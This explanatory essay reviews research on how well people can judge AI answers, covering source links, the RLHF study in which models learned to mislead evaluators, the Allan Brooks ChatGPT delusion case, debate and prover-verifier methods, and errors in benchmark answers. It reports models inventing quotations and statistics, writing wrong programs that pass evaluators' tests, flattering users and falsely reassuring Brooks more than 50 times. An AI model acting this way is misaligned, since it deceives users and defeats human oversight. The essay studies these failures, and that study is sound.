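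Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants evidently valued having an explanation whether or not the answer it supported was correct.

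Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, improving discernment by 16 points when there was no explanation. Most of the benefit seems to have come from people who opened the links. When participants opened them, they accepted 82% of correct answers and 63% of wrong ones, a discernment of 19 points. When they didn't, they accepted about 75% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

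The questions came from facts in children's books, and the sources were real, relevant and readable. A non-specialist who opens the sources for a research-level derivation finds papers as hard to follow as the derivation. A chatbot may also invent its references, as the disappointed specialist who commented on Newport's post discovered. A non-specialist can find out that a paper doesn't exist, but a real paper may still not support the claim.

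Kim and colleagues also found that people noticed some contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt anyway.

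A contradiction is good evidence of an error, and readers can sometimes spot one without expertise. But most participants still accepted the wrong answer to a question that needed only a rough division. Contradictions in a technical argument are usually harder to spot, and models may make fewer obvious ones as they improve.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge an answer can decline to form an opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people do this much less when AI advice is available. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that the model they used almost always got wrong.

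In the first experiment, 36% of people without access to the AI declined to answer, compared with 6% of those with access. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported the replication's figures, which show the largest effect of the five experiments. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, 17% declined without AI and 1% with it. Average confidence rose with AI from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

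Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right. But when reminded of the stakes before every question, participants with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. People also rarely declined to answer when the AI's advice appeared on screen without their asking.

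The researchers had picked questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, which makes the fall in accuracy less surprising. Participants may also have had decent reasons to trust the advice. Newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often answered most of the same questions correctly, and people who had found chatbots reliable about films would expect them to know these details. The better evidence that AI advice persuades people who can't check it is that so few who received it withheld judgment, even though many participants without AI recognized that they didn't know the answer.

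Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* reports a study finding that more advanced models were more accurate overall but also more likely to answer questions beyond their abilities. When a model gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know," a non-specialist loses a warning that takes no expertise to understand and has to find the error.

### Training models to win approval

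Companies commonly refine language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) present what they call the first systematic study of whether this happens under ordinary training, when no one intends to make the model deceptive.

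The passages in their reading task were several thousand words long. For each question about a passage, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

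The researchers tried two sources of reward for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

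RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it had a large effect on the evaluators.

| Task and source of reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points | +15.6 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points | +7.4 points |
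| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points | +14.4 points |

The false acceptance rate, f, rose by about 24 points in both versions of the reading task and by 18 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from comparing easy questions with hard ones.

The last two columns show which answers received the extra approval. Let x be the change in the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, and y the change in the share that are correct and accepted. If the model's accuracy stays the same, approval changes by x + y and errors change by x − y. For programming, x is about 14 points and y is about zero, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the reading task with judgments of arguments, x is about 11 points and y is about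 −5. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, and their judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations and economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The evaluator could read the passage but had only three minutes to check it.

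After RLHF, the programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test, so the worse program looked better. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

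Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval had caused the misleading answers. The result is somewhat reassuring about models trained on problems with checkable answers, but less so about subjects where developers still depend on human ratings.

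The experiment is limited evidence about today's systems. The models were small, the programming reward deliberately imitated a weak check, and the evaluators, who could read the passages and write code, lacked time more than knowledge. People who lack the knowledge might be easier to mislead, or they might already accept so many wrong answers that training the model could add few more. In Shekar and colleagues' study, for example, readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy medical answers from GPT-3.

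Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports a more recent Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals objected to a model's answers when they thought they were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model turned to flattery and other forms of persuasion. The study didn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Its finding is still a problem for Goldman's suggestion that a novice can learn something from how well an expert answers objections.

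### Apparent progress without greater accuracy

With increases in f as large as those Wen and colleagues measured, a model can seem much better without becoming more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and a reader accepts 85% of the correct ones. If f rises from 0.6 to 0.8, acceptance changes by

(1 − p)Δf = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The reader accepts 82.5% of answers instead of 72.5%, and every additional answer accepted is wrong. If f had stayed at 0.6, the model would have had to improve from 50% to 90% correct to produce the same rise, and the two changes would look equally large to this reader.

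The change in f also makes later improvements harder to see. Discernment has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05, so if the model now improves from 50% to 90% correct, acceptance rises by only 2 points. Lovely worried that people would miss real progress. These readers would miss most of it, having earlier perceived a large improvement that did not occur.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Hill and Freedman (2025) told his story in the New York Times, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*. It began when his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot. He had no history of mental illness, according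 to DT Next's reprint of the article.

Brooks and ChatGPT called the supposed discovery "chronoarithmics". He came to believe it could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Futurism reports that, as proof, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have used the ideas to break through high-level security. When Brooks asked what was happening, it told him, "You’re changing reality — from your phone." He began warning everyone he could reach, including cybersecurity agencies.

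Brooks had doubts but couldn't check the mathematics. More than 50 times he asked ChatGPT, the system that had persuaded him, whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. A judge who says yes whether or not a claim is true has h equal to f, so a yes is no evidence, however often one asks.

At least one sign of trouble didn't require mathematics to spot. In one of his warnings, Brooks accidentally wrote "chromoarithmics", and ChatGPT adopted the new name without comment. A careful collaborator would probably have asked which word he meant, but the slip was easy to miss after hundreds of hours of conversation.

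Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT's claims when he turned to Google's Gemini, which contradicted them. He wrote to ChatGPT that he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone". He didn't need to understand the mathematics any better to accept Gemini's answer. Gemini hadn't taken part in the conversation, and its answer matched what he might have expected at the start, since amateurs very rarely discover mathematics that can take down the internet.

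According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, told the Times that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that their answers have become absurd and correcting them. If she is right, even a new conversation with the same model would be a better check than another question in the old one, and a sceptical question to a mathematician would be better still.

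Brooks's case is extreme, and journalists chose it partly for that reason, so it can't show how often chatbots convince people of false mathematics. Longreads adds that GPT-5, released that August, was said to flatter users less. In March 2026, Paech, Klyman and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how users and chatbots interact during these long delusional conversations.

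## Whether debate and criticism by AI help non-specialists judge

A second chatbot ended Brooks's delusion by contradicting the first. Researchers have tested more deliberate versions of this, having AI models argue with each other or criticize each other's work to help a person judge an answer they couldn't have judged alone. These methods work well when the person can read and understand the deciding evidence, but have helped much less when the person can't.

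### An adviser, a debate and a critic

In the simplest procedure, called consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to agree. Researchers usually tell the model which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time.

In a debate, two models, usually copies of the same one, defend opposite answers. In many versions, each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. They then read and criticize each other's arguments. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

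In AI criticism, one model writes an answer, another lists only its faults, and the judge reads both. But a judge who couldn't assess the answer may be no better at assessing the criticism. Adding a reply to the criticism, and then a reply to that, turns the procedure into a debate.

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one model defends the earlier proof that 2 = 1. Its opponent only needs to point out that the cancellation divides by zero, and the judge can then check that one step instead of the whole proof. This would save the judge much more work in a fifty-step derivation.

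Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a wrong answer and show it in a step the judge understands. If the flaw is that a theorem doesn't apply to a certain kind of surface, the judge hears one model say that it applies and the other say that it doesn't. The models can break the dispute into smaller ones, but they may never reach one that the judge can settle. A model defending a wrong answer can also invent a flaw in the correct one, and the judge has to recognize that the flaw isn't real.

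### Stories that the judges could not read

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between one correct and one wrong answer to each question about science-fiction stories they were never shown. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words.

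Human judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single adviser, and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The 21 judges had completed training and passed a test that removed nine others, so they were probably more careful than most chatbot users.

A judge in this experiment accepts exactly one of two answers, so the hit rate equals the judge's accuracy and the false acceptance rate is whatever remains. Discernment is therefore

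h − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

which gives 0.20 without help, 0.56 with an adviser and 0.76 with a debate.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The AI models that served as judges in these tests made more mistakes when advisers were more persuasive, much as training for approval misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. But making debaters more persuasive reduced mistakes, because the added skill helped the side with the correct answer more.

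But these judges lacked only the text, not the skill to understand it, as a non-specialist would. If a debater quotes the line in which a character confesses, the judge knows as much about the confession as the debater does. Someone who has never studied algebraic geometry would still know less than the debater after reading the faulty line of a derivation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. They suggest that debates about mathematics might need simulators and debates about physics might need experimental data, so that judges have stronger evidence than the debaters' word.

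### When the adviser is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to outperform. A real chatbot gives the answer it rates most likely, and is usually right on many questions. In both studies in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the model was usually right.

In the first study, each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. All participants could question GPT-3.5, whose first answer was right on three of the four questions. Before that, half the participants read an argument for each possible answer.

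Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% right by accepting the model's first answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Offering a bonus made no clear difference either.

The two arguments did help on the questions that the model had got wrong. Those questions were a quarter of the total, so if the whole four-point difference came from them, accuracy on them rose by about 16 points. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. They point to a similar pattern in an earlier study with AI judges, but those judges also did worse when the model was right.

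In the conversations, participants reached the correct answer 72 times after the model first got it wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model later gave the correct answer, so the participant may only have followed it. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model whose false claims were consistent with each other.

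People in the second study had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 UK freelancers each answered 48 questions in much the same subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of points to look into. For a translation from English into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested checking exactly what two of the words meant. Such a list is a mild form of criticism, since it directs readers to places where the answer might be wrong.

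The lists didn't help. People with the lists got 73% right and people without them got 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. The lists may have been poor, because specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but their results fit the explanation in the paper's title, that people who have already read an answer tend to look for evidence in its favour.

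Accepting every answer may be sensible for someone who only wants correct answers, and it works better as models improve. Khan's judges were right 88% of the time, so they would have done worse than a person who accepted every answer from a model that was right 95% of the time. But that person has no discernment, so they could never tell from the answers that one model was better than another.

### Questions from science

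In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

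Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while judges who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant but easy to overrate, because people who start at 41% on questions with two options could gain about nine points by guessing at random. The group with the adviser started at about 50%, so guessing would not have improved its score.

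The last column of this table shows how much more often each group would accept a model's answers if the model improved from 40% to 80% correct and the group's discernment stayed the same.

| Judges and help | Correct choices | Discernment | Rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, no help | 60% | 0.20 | 8 points |
| Khan and colleagues, single adviser | 78% | 0.56 | 22 points |
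| Khan and colleagues, debate | 88% | 0.76 | 30 points |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 49% | −0.03 | −1 point |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58% | 0.15 | 6 points |

Debate would mainly help judges who lack only access to the text. Any benefit to judges who lack knowledge of the subject would be small and uncertain.

Two of Carro and colleagues' other results are more encouraging. When they pooled the verdicts of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, the combined verdict was right 65% of the time. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a judge who relied only on those would have to leave most questions open.

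These were factual claims, which a reader can understand without being able to follow a derivation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) included harder material in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. More than 420 people without specialist training answered questions from several collections, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Working individually and without help, they got 38% right on GPQA Diamond and about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini got 68% and 19%.

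The researchers then took the questions the model was least confident about, across all subjects, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. They improved by 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. They tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second even when the second was correct.

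A real debate, in which each side criticizes the other's argument, might have done better than two explanations side by side. At most about 15 of the questions came from GPQA, too few to show whether this kind of help works on graduate science.

AI help has done better on work that people can check for themselves. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases against a list of requirements, and an AI assistant made them faster and more accurate. The paper recommends looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, but many research-level derivations don't meet that condition.

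### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of giving the reader a helper. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a much larger model to play two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". In both roles they rewarded solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process for several rounds.

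The aim is for the verifier to accept the helpful model's correct solutions (h close to 1) and reject every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it (f close to 0). The second requirement is stricter than a low f on ordinary mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people benefited, giving human checkers 45 seconds per solution. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. As the helpful model went through rounds of training with a verifier, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. However, it ended up solving fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

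The errors in the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers admit was flawed. Training against a verifier therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions, so a clear layout is not evidence that a solution is correct.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solution so that it is easier to verify. The paper lists tests with people as future work.

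Kirchner's checkers could presumably all have done grade-school mathematics given more than 45 seconds. A clearer solution saves such people time, but someone who doesn't know what the terms in a proof mean needs more than a clear layout. Another approach is to write the proof so that a computer can check it, which doesn't require the reader to follow the steps.

### Asking a second chatbot

Most people can paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask whether it is right, though they can't arrange a three-round debate with verified quotations. How much they learn depends on whether the second chatbot makes the same mistakes as the first.

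*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on nearly 4,000 questions, many of them about spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI. The correlation between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a small group of people. The figures imply that when one of the two models was wrong, the other was also wrong roughly 70% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the overlap may differ on ordinary questions. The models also answered separately, and a second chatbot that can see the first one's reasoning might catch more errors or might accept them.

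Agreement between models that share mistakes is weak evidence that an answer is right, and an objection can also be weak evidence that it is wrong. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a second chatbot reviewing its answers objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the correct ones. An objection then raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to only 23%. If the second chatbot objects to just 40% of the wrong answers because it shares the first one's mistakes, an objection raises that chance from 10% to only 13%.

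People who work with a model may also become worse at catching its errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, groups without help were right on 37% of the questions that Claude got wrong, while groups that had seen three candidate answers from Claude, each with a reason, were right on only 21%. The researchers didn't set this up as a controlled comparison, but the result fits what Recchia and Xu found.

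Users will probably do better to ask a second chatbot for the strongest case against the first one's answer than to ask whether the answer is right, and to do so before they become attached to it. They can then look for an objection they can check without help, such as a division by zero or a reference that doesn't exist. If the two chatbots disagree about something the user can't check, a third may only repeat their errors, so the user has good reason to ask a specialist.

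## How far specialists themselves can be relied on

Asking a specialist helps only if the specialist can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. On GPQA, specialists got 65% of the questions in their own fields right, and research-level derivations are harder to judge than multiple-choice questions. It's also unclear how closely a specialist's field has to match the question. A field can be as wide as mathematics or as narrow as a topic on which a dozen researchers have published, and an AI system's answer may look sound to everyone except those dozen people.

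### Ten questions with sealed answers

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research on 5 February 2026. They said they had already solved each one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not put the answers online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the originals on 13 February. AI systems were therefore unlikely to find the answers by searching, and the mathematicians couldn't revise them after seeing what the systems produced.

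The organizers first tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Together, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Howlett (2026) in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Even this slightly overstates the systems' success, because a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed.

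OpenAI spent the week running an unreleased model on the questions and posted ten attempts on 14 February. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". He also admitted that the methodology left "a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. On the day OpenAI posted the attempts, mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the number to five because it now believed its answer to question 2 was wrong. It said several others were still under review.

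Expert feedback had supported a claim that other experts overturned within a week. OpenAI doesn't say who had read the answer to question 2, so the first readers may have been mathematicians from a neighbouring field. OpenAI had also picked the best of several attempts for some questions and asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, which makes it harder to tell how much the model did alone.

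*RMA* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, released no solution to four of the ten questions. Leaving a question blank spares specialists the hours they can spend checking a confident wrong proof. Howlett described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense" and expected experts to need days to vet them. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

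### How the mathematicians found the errors

Once the answers were public, anyone could reject some of the attempts. Martin Hairer's question was whether two probability measures were equivalent. They aren't, so an AI proof that they are must be wrong. But a proof can reach the right conclusion and still be invalid, and somebody then has to find the bad step.

Mohammed Abouzaid's question was about smoothing the corners and edges of certain surfaces in four-dimensional space. He knew the AI proofs had a gap before he found it, because they moved each corner and each edge into a standard position with no discussion of whether these choices were compatible. He then read one proof carefully and traced the error to a claim that one can choose non-overlapping neighbourhoods for the edges and the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. A non-specialist can understand this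 error once someone points it out, as the inventors of debate hoped, but would probably not have known where to look.

Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a particular long-run distribution, and ruled out processes whose rules use the formula for that distribution. The models mostly offered a standard recipe that works for any distribution but uses its formula in the rules. Some answers replaced the forbidden formula with an equivalent one from Williams's research with a colleague. A reader who didn't know the two formulas were equivalent could easily have thought these answers met the condition.

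Mathematicians from outside a subfield can also reject correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's answers to question 7, one valid and one with a "highly concealed" fatal error. People who work on this question conventionally assume that the groups involved are linear, though such groups aren't always linear. A mathematician who didn't know the convention might mark a valid proof wrong for relying on it. Narrow expertise can therefore help a judge accept more valid proofs as well as fewer flawed ones.

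Tammy Kolda, who contributed question 10, judged the best AI answer better than her own. It needed less computation because it used an idea she hadn't thought of but found obvious in hindsight. She then searched for the idea and found it in an earlier paper. Her experience counts against Goedecke's claim that people have trouble recognizing intelligence greater than their own, at least when the better answer is in their own field.

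### A published physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

In late 2025, the physicist Stephen Hsu published a peer-reviewed paper in *Physics Letters B* and said its main idea had come from GPT-5. OpenAI's Greg Brockman promoted the paper. Hsu's *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes using some models to generate research steps and separate ones to verify them.

Hsu's paper is about possible changes to quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, evolution is linear, meaning that a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of what each state would have become. Physicists have considered nonlinear versions, but these can conflict with relativity, for example by allowing faster-than-light signals. The paper derives a test for such conflicts from a method named after Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Roughly, the method requires that the result not depend on the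 order in which one advances time in distant regions.

Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, at first wrote in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that he had no reason to believe the paper was wrong, but that it was unnecessary because physicists had known the answer to its question for 35 years. On 7 December 2025 he updated the post to say that, on closer inspection, he had found a more serious problem. His manuscript, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that GPT-5's criterion tests whether the Hamiltonian, the quantity that governs how a system evolves, is built from local ingredients, rather than whether the nonlinear theory violates relativity. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the correct criterion 35 years earlier.

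The two properties would differ in a Hamiltonian built from local quantities, all measured in one laboratory, but multiplied by a number that depends on the state of a distant particle. Disturbing that particle would immediately change what happens in the laboratory.

Hsu defends the general approach, arguing that models can make nontrivial contributions to physics if people use them properly, and that generating and verifying answers in separate steps is more reliable than asking once. But The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he also compares AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss. Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* links to a conversation about AI and theoretical physics between Hsu, Oppenheim and a third physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri. Hsu's defence is reasonable, but it doesn't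 show that this criterion tests the right property.

Kajuri explains in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu's method is based on the reasoning that an idea is probably good if the models come to agree after criticizing each other's work. Their agreement is weaker evidence when the models share mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found they often do.

General training in physics was evidently not enough to settle the matter. Hsu is a theoretical physicist, and the journal's reviewers presumably were too. Even Oppenheim, who knew the older work on nonlinear quantum mechanics, needed a second look to find the problem. An outsider using Goldman's criteria would see a peer-reviewed paper on one side and a blog post and a manuscript on the other, and would probably trust the paper, which would be a mistake if Oppenheim is right.

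A specialist may be good at rejecting false statements and still fail to notice that a model has changed the question. Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that these are separate skills. In one experiment he cites, estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did undergraduates, but the agents largely denied it, whereas the students admitted it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Requarth concedes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field, so this evidence is only indirect.

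### Errors in specialists' own answers

Specialists also write the reference answers for benchmarks. Experts wrote the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the collection in which Ren and colleagues found so many shortcuts. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the reference answers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

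*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that the exam's makers then did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, the rate rose from 18% to 25% if a single expert's dissent was enough to count against a question. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many specialists must object before an answer counts as wrong.

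Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam also included only questions that leading models had failed, which raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that specialists write 100 questions and get the reference answer right on 95, and that the models answer 80% of those 95 correctly. The filter removes 76 good questions and leaves 19. It keeps all five questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Five of the remaining 24 reference answers, or 21%, are wrong, although the specialists were right 95% of the time. The audit is therefore strong evidence that this exam had unreliable answers and much weaker evidence that specialists are often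 wrong.

A flawed set of reference answers can still reveal progress. If 29% of them are wrong and no model gives the same wrong answers, marking by them accepts 71% of correct answers and almost no incorrect ones. If a model improved from 40% to 80% correct, its score would rise by 28 points, compared with the 2 points that the trusting non-specialist would notice. But a perfect model would score only 71%, and a higher score would suggest that the model had learned the exam's mistakes.

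Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). Its update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A breakdown by systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of the original 350.

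Some of these corrections changed a problem's wording or marking, so not all 147 original answers were wrong. The earlier estimate was still far too low. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days, so few people could have checked the whole collection. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it, according to Miller (2026) in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, and one person could hardly have been a specialist in all the subjects they covered.

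### Judges who know the question

One way to find a specialist close enough to the question is to ask people who have just done the same research, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the two machine-learning papers. They call this a shadow evaluation and prefer it to submitting AI papers for blind peer review, which they consider overstretched and partly random. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' attempts. Having worked on the question themselves, they could tell that the main difficulty remained, which an outsider might have missed on seeing completed experiments and a written paper.

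Two specialists can disagree even about short claims. *HERA* (2026) tested an AI agent that measures quantum devices, and two experts graded 212 items from its claims. For 67 of the items, at least one expert thought the item couldn't be verified, but both thought so for only eight. On the other 145, they gave the same grade 65% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreements were about partial credit. One expert marked an item correct and the other marked it wrong in only nine cases (6%).

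### How narrow the expertise has to be

The First Proof team combined close expertise with independent review in its second round, in June 2026. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new questions. They recruited 30 referees, three for each question, from people the question's author had suggested. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten questions received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

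One question was whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. Two systems, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, submitted what they claimed were complete proofs that it can't. Three referees judged ProofCouncil's proof correct and novel. All three rejected ChatGPT's because it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. Both proofs reached the same correct conclusion, so checking them against a reference answer couldn't have shown which one was flawed. The organizers remark that a non-expert would find the error in ChatGPT's proof hard to isolate.

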